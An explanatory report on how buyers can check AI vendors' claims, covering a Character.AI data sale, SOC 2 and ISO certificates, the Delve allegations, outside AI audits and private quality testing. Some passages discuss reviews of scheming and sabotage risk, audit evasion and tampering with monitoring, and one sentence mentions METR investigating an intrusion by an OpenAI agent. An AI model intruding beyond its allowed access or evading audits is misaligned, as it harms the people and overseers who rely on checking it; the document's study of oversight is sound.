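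People disagreed about what the buyer would owe users. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that a new owner would have to follow the old policy until users consented to a change. The states argued that nothing in the deal required this. In *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, Duncan (2026) writes for Oregon's justice department that the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests. A user could have read the whole privacy policy without learning who was right. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

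The same buyer won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service, and that user information will transfer so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't limit what the owner can do with the chats later. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December and closing expected around the end of the month.

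The buyer does not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. This protects only minors the company has identified, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult might still be transferred. The announcement also contains no promise to delete the data that is not transferred.

### A denial that outsiders could not check

Promises about staff access are the hardest to test, as a dispute over a biology result showed. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembled part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had used Claude during a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it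 first?* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, and that he stopped using Claude even though the company denied it. According to The New York Times, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took anything, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

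The similarity of the two findings is weaker evidence of a leak than it looks. Both groups studied the same family of enzymes, and earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the pattern. Suppose an independent search would find the same pattern half the time, and a team that had read Mestre's drafts would always find it. The match then only doubles the odds of a leak. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 should move to 1 to 500.

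Better evidence would be a list of the model's training data and a log of every employee who opened the account. Anthropic holds both, but even if it published them, outsiders would need some reason to think they were complete. Mestre could publish dated drafts, but those would show only when he had the idea, not who read it. Anthropic's denial is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

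### What the certificates examine

Companies answer such doubts by pointing to certificates. The most common in the United States is SOC 2, which is technically a report containing an accountant's opinion. It concerns the company's controls, which are safeguards or routines such as cancelling a departing employee's access within a day. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

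| Document | What the outside auditor examines | What a buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the controls are well designed, on one date | Whether staff follow them |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | What happened in other products or at other times |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing security risks | Whether it keeps a particular promise about prompts |
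| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing the risks of its AI | Whether any given model is accurate or safe |

In all four cases, the company under examination chooses and pays the auditor. An ISO certificate is a page or two long and usually lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. For ISO 27001, a buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards the company chose to include. ISO 42001 covers how a company assigns responsibility and assesses risks, which is less than AI customers might expect from its name. Testing the models themselves is part of a safety audit.

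A SOC 2 report can run to a hundred pages, most of which a buyer can skim. Four things are worth finding:

1. The scope, in the system description. It should name the product the buyer will use. Look for outside companies that the auditor left out, because an app's report may exclude the host that runs its model.
2. The period. If a Type II report ended ten months ago, ask for something that covers the gap.
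3. The exceptions, in the table of tests. These are the cases where a control failed, and the company often adds an explanation at the end.
4. The auditor's name and opinion, at the front. Check that the firm has a licence. A "qualified" opinion means that the auditor found a significant problem.

The buyer should then search the table for the promise that matters. If no control covers deleting prompts or keeping them out of training data, the auditor did not test that promise, however good the rest of the report is. In the office manager's case, a clean report on the app's maker may not cover the company that receives the contract text.

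Even a relevant test can miss failures, because auditors check samples. If a vendor fails to carry out 5% of deletions and the auditor examines 25, the chance of finding no failures is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If the auditor examines 60, the chance falls to just under 5%. Sampling also works only if the vendor gives the auditor a complete list to draw from.

### The Delve allegations

These weaknesses exist even when the auditor is honest. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies had bought reports without a real audit. The accused company, Delve, sells software that helps start-ups pass SOC 2 and similar examinations, and advertised that it could help them pass in days.

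In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former Delve customer. The main evidence is a spreadsheet with links to draft reports, which Delve left publicly accessible in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among 575 leaked files, and 493 of those reports contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* describes them as 493 near-identical reports, but one shared sentence doesn't establish that.

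Delve denies the allegations. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive called the first version of the claims "falsified", and said that human error had exposed the document and that customers' reports were valid. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a reasonable explanation for shared descriptions of controls, since many small companies use the same cloud services and buy similar safeguards.

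Identical results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found that 259 Type II reports all recorded that four controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had a significant change in staff roles or lost a customer. If each company had a 99% chance of no change in roles during its audit period, and the companies were independent, the chance of no change at any of them would be about 7%. At 95% each, it would be about two in a million. The reports also shared mistakes, including a remark about incidents under a control about cybersecurity insurance, and the same missing word.

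DeepDelver also alleges that some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had described its own systems. An auditor might replace placeholder text in a draft after examining the evidence, which could be checked by comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers. DeepDelver maintains that audit firms signed the text unchanged. The writer is anonymous and unhappy with Delve, and admits that the customer company passed on security claims it knew were false. That admission makes the account more believable in one way, but it also gives the writer a reason to blame somebody else.

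Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but thought them specific enough to take seriously. WeMoral reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties and that customers brought a class action, but neither would prove fraud. Anyone with the leaked files can check the shared text, so that part of the case is strong. The claim that Delve and the auditors knowingly faked their work needs evidence from inside those firms.

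If DeepDelver's account is right, buyers could have caught the problem. Quite a few large companies ticked a box without opening the report. Others asked to see the penetration test, an attempted break-in by hired specialists, and DeepDelver's company could not produce one because it had only run an automated scan. Asking for one underlying document takes little effort, and a vendor that did the work should have it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates prove flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

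That spring, malware got into software made by LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers, even though the company held security certificates. The software lets developers send requests to many vendors' models through one interface. The incident does not show that the certificates were fake, because an honest SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company has sensible controls, and attackers sometimes get past them.

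The certificates may also have covered the wrong risk for many users. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* explains that customers can run the software on their own machines, in which case no data reaches LiteLLM's servers by default. For those customers the danger is in the code they install, so they need to know who can publish a new version and how to check it before running it. The page reports a clean scan of the packaged software, but such scans mostly look for known flaws and can miss newly added malicious code.

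LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces a new report and a partnership with Vanta, another compliance software company, to renew its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates. A buyer should still look for the name of the audit firm, because Vanta can collect evidence but an independent accountant has to sign the opinion.

### Making a false promise expensive

A contract can change how much a vendor stands to lose by breaking a promise. Suppose the vendor gains g from breaking the promise, customers discover this with probability d, and the vendor then owes them L. The vendor has a financial reason to keep the promise only if d × L is greater than g.

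Standard contracts often cap liability at about a year's fees. If a customer pays $20,000 a year and has a 2% chance of discovering a breach, the vendor's expected cost from a breach is $400. If the contract raises the chance of discovery to 20% and the cap to $500,000, the expected cost becomes $100,000. Liability worked well in Dulleck and colleagues' experimental markets with students, where every shortfall was discovered, but an AI customer has to negotiate for a way to discover breaches.

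Audit rights are the most useful contract terms for checking a vendor's promises about data. A useful clause lets the customer, or an auditor it chooses, see deletion records and a log of which employees opened the customer's data. A right to receive the vendor's latest SOC 2 report is much weaker. The clause should also cover the companies the vendor passes text to, or the vendor could comply fully while its hosting company keeps everything.

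A vendor's promise can stop applying without the customer knowing. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice, perhaps 30 days ahead, before it changes its retention rules, starts using a new host or sells the business. The customer should then be able to leave and have its data deleted. The contract should also require prompt notice of a court order, where the law allows that.

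The customer can ask for a higher liability cap, or no cap, for breaches of confidentiality. But a large award is worth little if the vendor is bankrupt, because the customer has to wait for payment with the other creditors. Short retention protects the customer better in that case, since anyone who buys the vendor cannot receive text it has already deleted.

Most small customers can't negotiate any of this. But the office manager can choose a business plan over a consumer one and ask the app's maker which companies receive the text. She can also remove names and prices from the contract before pasting it in, which keeps those details private even if every promise is false.

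Regulators can demand records that customers never see. Everalbum, a photo app, had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it kept them, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. The commission also pursues false claims about performance. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector had scored 53% in a test on general text. In Europe, fines under data-protection law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

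Such cases are few compared with the number of vendors, and they usually come after customers have relied on the false claim. The Character.AI sale is a partial exception because the states intervened before any data moved. In November they were objecting to the sale of 2.1 million minors' accounts, and the terms announced in December exclude minors' accounts.

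## What third-party audits and evaluations can show

A SOC 2 auditor checks a company's security practices but does not test its models. Other outside organizations test the models or examine how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. They use the terms "evaluation", "assessment", "review" and "audit" loosely, so what the company let them see is a better guide than the label to what their work can show.

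### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Public benchmarking doesn't require the company's permission. A tester such as ARC Prize sends questions to a released model through the API that customers use. The company can't block a bad result, but the tester sees only the model's answers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, from the nonprofit testing group METR, lists 15 of the group's model evaluations and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Only three are labeled "No company involvement", and all three tested Chinese models (DeepSeek and Qwen). Every listed evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership.

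Outside evaluators test a model before release on terms the company agrees to. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, but mainly interpreted evidence that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

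A third approach is to review the report in which a company argues that its models are safe enough. An outsider looks for weak steps in the argument, which can work even without private access. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had already published and raised new concerns that narrowed the conclusions it could support. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Reviewers who find bad arguments this way may still not notice facts that the company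 left out.

A full audit is meant to close that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper reported that this kind of auditing did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer.

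### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader still has to take on trust. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Access and length | Example of a conclusion | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, with API access to several versions and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence" that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; staff who ignore written policy; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
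| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with log samples, internal records and interviews across the company | The company followed its release procedure, and the auditor reproduced its test results | Problems outside the auditor's sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and freedom to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
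| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Compromised chips; evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The example conclusion covers one system, one kind of harm and three weeks of testing, which is far from enough evidence to conclude that the company is safe. An audit at this level can still catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a basic safeguard that doesn't work.

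An AAL-2 auditor gathers more direct evidence by repeating a sample of the company's tests, comparing release checklists with what staff say happened, and verifying that the model it examines is the one customers receive. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that its sample is representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so AAL-2 is much better at finding mistakes than fraud.

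Even an accurate audit can mislead if readers apply it to things the auditor didn't examine. A company may have a well-protected public model and a riskier internal one. It may loosen a filter after the auditor leaves. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still help with them when software links many small steps together. A company with a secure API may guard its weights badly, and a thief who stole them could run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. Customers also need to know about the particular product, because even an excellent audit of the developer would not show the office manager how the contract app cuts long documents to fit.

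The paper calls AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. For AAL-3, the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing, which is technically hard, because a secret training run would otherwise leave no trace in the records the auditor sees. AAL-3 also requires logs the company cannot secretly alter, years of automatic monitoring, and several accredited auditors with a body to oversee them. AAL-4 adds hardware checks, formally verified software and physical inspections, and its auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

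For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, and its lead author runs an institute that promotes AI auditing. These ties are a reason for caution about how favourably the paper rates existing work, though it also criticises that work bluntly.

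### METR's assessments in 2026

METR worked under several different agreements in 2026. Their terms show what companies will currently accept.

| Work | What METR could use | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, unedited reasoning and non-public information | They could leave silently or redact their information, but could not approve the public report |
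| Test of Mythos 5.1, published in September | Ten business days of API access and Anthropic's own data | Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | The private risk report, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether that mattered |

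METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report, METR wrote it. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

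However, a company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. All four named companies stayed, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked its private report and left. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases it also withheld an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions. Those choices are understandable in a first attempt, but a customer choosing a vendor wants to compare the companies.

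The October review was smaller. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes it as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped publication. It suggested minor changes in wording and method, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Readers know this only because the reviewers said so, and every published review should include a similar statement.

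Anthropic's August report also shows why the scope of a review matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, that for about eleven months the company had not run its blocking filters on contractors' chats. METR's reviews covered the sections on misalignment and automated research. Someone who knew only that METR had "reviewed the risk report" might wrongly assume it had looked into the filters too.

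METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, since a company would want a warning to come while the risk is still low.

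Anthropic's private report on how much AI had sped up its research was less certain than the public version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but without access like METR's, outsiders could not have seen how close that estimate was to two.

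METR also made its own estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Brinsa, between 12 August and 29 October it received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models for this assessment, but it separately tested one of them before release.

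Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covered only uncertainty about each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is some reassurance that it did not simply repeat their claims.

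Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

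Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to rivals. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and the public couldn't tell the difference. METR saw the evidence before the redactions and based its conclusions on it, so readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

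Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The story omitted that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks and changed the baseline from about 19 months to one year. A buyer who sees an audit cited in a headline or advertisement should read the auditor's own wording before relying on it.

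None of METR's agreements fits neatly into one of the four levels. The November assessment lasted eleven weeks and included staff interviews and extensive internal records, as AAL-2 would require. But METR worked from Anthropic's figures and did not rerun a sample of the company's tests. The assessment also concerns how fast Anthropic is improving its models, so it is little help to someone who wants to know whether Claude will misread a contract.

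### A test that kept the questions secret

Like ARC Prize, any evaluator who tests a closed model through its API has to trust the company not to keep the questions. The company could remove this risk by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but it would risk losing its most valuable property. In August 2026, Google and several partners tried a way to avoid both risks, using an older and relatively small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

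The evaluator was AVERI, the institute that Brundage leads. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* gives a detailed account of the test, which worked roughly like this:

1. AVERI obtained unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by the benchmarking group MLCommons. Google supplied the model and the code to run it.
2. Each side reviewed the other's code. A side could black out sections containing trade secrets, but those sections could call only approved functions with no route to the network. A tool from the nonprofit OpenMined checked this, so AVERI could approve code it couldn't read and still know that the code couldn't send its prompts to Google.
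3. Both sides used hardware attestation to confirm which code would run in a secure enclave on Google's cloud. After they approved it, the encrypted prompts and weights entered the enclave.
4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only the old public model GPT-2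 and a small public sample of a biology dataset.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, states that "Google cannot see the evaluator’s test prompts". The design was meant to ensure this, but the partners' technical report, as MINT describes it, lists three gaps. First, rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts was too much work, so some of Google's code was neither inspected nor covered by the restrictions on blacked-out sections. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Second, outsiders cannot reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into it. Third, Google's services sign and verify the attestation. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google for part of the proof that Google could not see their questions.

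Even a perfect test in the enclave would show only how one set of weights behaved there. Auditors would need further evidence that the service customers use runs the same weights with the same filters.

The partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini, so the public learned that two organisations could run such a test but nothing about how safe the model was. The technical report puts the extra computing below 5%, citing measurements by the chip maker NVIDIA, and attributes most of the expense to legal agreements and code review. The test fitted on one GPU, but larger models need many chips working together, and the partners list encrypted clusters as their next goal.

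This is promising for evaluators who must keep their questions secret, such as governments testing for dangerous cyber abilities. A business with 50 test questions about supplier contracts has less to gain, because it can simply write new questions and has far less to lose if Google sees the old ones.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, as they do their SOC 2 auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts were fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A contract can guarantee the fee whatever the auditor finds, but it is much harder to keep the auditor from worrying about losing next year's work over a bad verdict.

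Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If every client pays the same, an auditor needs at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist AI auditor might also need other kinds of clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

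METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. AVERI accepts API credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, but refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. MINT reports that it took no compensation for the Gemini test. These policies remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators still depend on companies for access, so a company can exert pressure by threatening to end the relationship.

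A company's right to choose its auditor can matter as much as the fee it pays. Suppose auditors approve 90% of well-run companies and 20% of badly run ones. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that a company is well run by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). But suppose the company can commission three independent audits and publish only the best. A badly run company will get at least one favourable report 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a well-run company almost always will. The published report then multiplies the odds by only about two, even though the auditor who wrote it was honest.

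A rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor would prevent this. Brundage has raised that idea, along with a fund that the whole industry pays into. In the meantime, a buyer can ask a vendor whether it commissioned any other audits and what happened to them.

### Government testers and the law

Government testers don't depend on fees from developers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's mission, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety, which it does partly by testing models for abilities that may pose risks. Its American counterpart belongs to NIST, the national standards agency, and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly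 tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings.

These institutes mainly serve governments. They test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so they would rarely notice that a model is poor at reading contracts. Their reports can also be hard to compare. UK AISI reports that participants at a meeting of national institutes in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a template for outside evaluators' reports should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models on their own, but not on how.

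The law is beginning to require audits. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MINT reports that they must commission independent audits of their compliance every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary. The auditor checks whether the company met its obligations, so a developer could pass with a mediocre model. The public summary may also leave out details a customer needs.

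The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. There are exceptions, for example when a developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. California also requires them to disclose how extensively they used outside evaluators. Neither law requires an independent audit, but both make developers' promises public, which gives outside reviewers something to check.

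The laws also differ in the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the European code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They find that the California and New York laws fully cover only information security and leave out the social harms. A company could therefore comply with both state laws without addressing emotional dependence, the harm that most worries the parent of a teenage user.

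All these rules are aimed at developers of powerful models. They do not cover most app makers, resellers and hosts of other companies' models. The office manager's vendor might truthfully advertise that an independent body audited the model's developer, even though nobody had examined the app.

### Questions to ask of any audit

A buyer can put six questions to the vendor, or look for the answers in the audit report:

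1. What was the scope? Ask which products and risks the auditor examined and what the two sides agreed to leave out. When METR researchers investigated an intrusion by an OpenAI agent, MINT notes, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training.

2. Which version of the model did the auditor test? Get its exact name and date, and ask whether it had the same filters, system prompt and tools as the product on sale. The snapshot that METR tested before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 appears in METR's November assessment as "Model 3 Early". A buyer would want to know whether anything changed between that snapshot and the released model.

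3. What access did the auditor have? It may have used only an API, or also seen internal records, interviewed staff or examined the weights. Ask which results the auditor produced itself and which it took from the company.

4. Who paid the auditor, and who chose it? The answer should include free credits, consulting work and shares in the company. Ask too whether the auditor expects more work from the same client.

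5. Could the company veto, edit or redact the report? If it could, look for a statement of whether it did and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Ask whether the auditor would have told anyone if the company had withdrawn.

6. When does the conclusion expire? Count from the date of the evidence, which may be much earlier than the date of publication. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. The report should also name the changes that would make its conclusions out of date. If the office manager's app switches to another model next month, an audit of the present one will no longer apply to it.

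## Testing a service yourself and watching it over time

The office manager can find out how well her app reads contracts today by asking it questions about contracts when she already knows the answers. If she repeats the same questions every month, she can also notice when the app gets worse. The test covers everything she pays for, including the hidden instructions, the harness and whichever host runs the model, and she doesn't need the vendor's permission to run it.

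### Building a private test

A good start is 50 to 100 tasks drawn at random from the last few months of real work, so that easy and hard cases appear about as often as they do in practice. People who pick tasks from memory tend to pick unusual ones. Rare cases where a mistake would be serious belong in a separate list with its own score. For contracts, that list might include an amendment that replaces the original notice period, and it should include a contract with no notice period, to check whether the model makes one up.

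The manager should write the correct answer and the pass rule before she sees any output. A rule such as "gives 90 days, counted from the end of a quarter" leaves no room for generous grading, unlike "explains the termination clause well." Asking for answers in a fixed form also helps. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, had models put their reasoning steps and final answer in separate labelled fields, so that differences in wording mattered less. If the task is to write a letter with no single right answer, two people can grade it without knowing which month it came from. A model can grade it too, but the grader's version must stay fixed, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the service.

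The questions should stay off the web, where they could end up in a model's training data. The vendor will still see them, so the manager should take the same precautions as with any contract and never upload the answers. She can hold back a third of the questions and use them only once a year. If scores rise on the regular questions but not on the held-back ones, the regular ones may have leaked.

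Each round of testing should use the same settings. OpenAI lets API customers set reasoning effort at levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and customers who don't set it get the current default, which may change between rounds. The tester should also fix the system prompt, the tools, the length limit and, where possible, the temperature, and turn off web search unless the task needs it. An app may hide all of these settings, in which case the date and the app's version number are the best available record.

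### How many questions it takes

The margin-of-error formula for vendors' scores also works for a private test. If a service answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the range runs from about 72% to 88%. A test of this size is enough to reject a service that gets half the contracts wrong, but it can't reliably distinguish 80% accuracy from 77%.

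Comparing two rounds is harder because chance affects both scores. Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of size d, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each round uses new questions, it needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

questions, where p is the accuracy. For a fall of 3 points from 80%, that comes to about 2,800 per round, which is more contracts than most offices have.

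Much of that variation comes from some questions being harder than others, and asking the same questions again removes it. The tester then looks only at questions whose result changed. If a share b of all the questions went from right to wrong and a share c went from wrong to right, accuracy fell by b − c, and detecting that fall takes about (b + c) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (b − c)² questions.

| How the tester looks for a 3-point fall | Questions per round |
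|---|---|
| New questions each time | 2,800 |
| Same questions: 10% get worse, 7% get better | 1,500 |
| Same questions: 5% get worse, 2% get better | 600 |

Running the test twice on the same day shows how many answers change when the service probably hasn't.

A small test can still catch a large fall in quality. Suppose that out of 60 answers, ten get worse and two get better, a net fall of 13 percentage points. If the service hadn't changed, each of those twelve changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. That is good reason to investigate, but a test this small could miss a smaller fall.

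Repeated runs help when a model passes some questions only part of the time. On a 200-question test, for example, a model might always pass 140 questions, always fail 20 and have an even chance on the other 40. With one run per round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 2.2 points. With five runs per round, it drops to 1 point, which is small enough to detect a 3-point fall with 80% power. The 1,000 calls in each round might cost $10 at a cent each, so the main expense is writing 200 good questions. The result applies only to those questions. If they leave out half the work the model is used for, more runs won't show how well it does that half.

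Someone who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to rerun the whole test after an alarm before complaining to the vendor or switching.

### Two periods of falling quality at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of what went wrong when users said Claude had become worse. Together they list six causes.

| Start | What changed | What users might notice | Fix |
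|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers, often several in a row | From 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | Misconfigured servers favoured tokens that made no sense in context | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, broken code | 2 September |
| 25–26 August 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | Worse answers, with no obvious pattern | 4 and 12 September |
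| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default effort fell from high to medium | Less careful work | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of answers | Worse code | 20 April |

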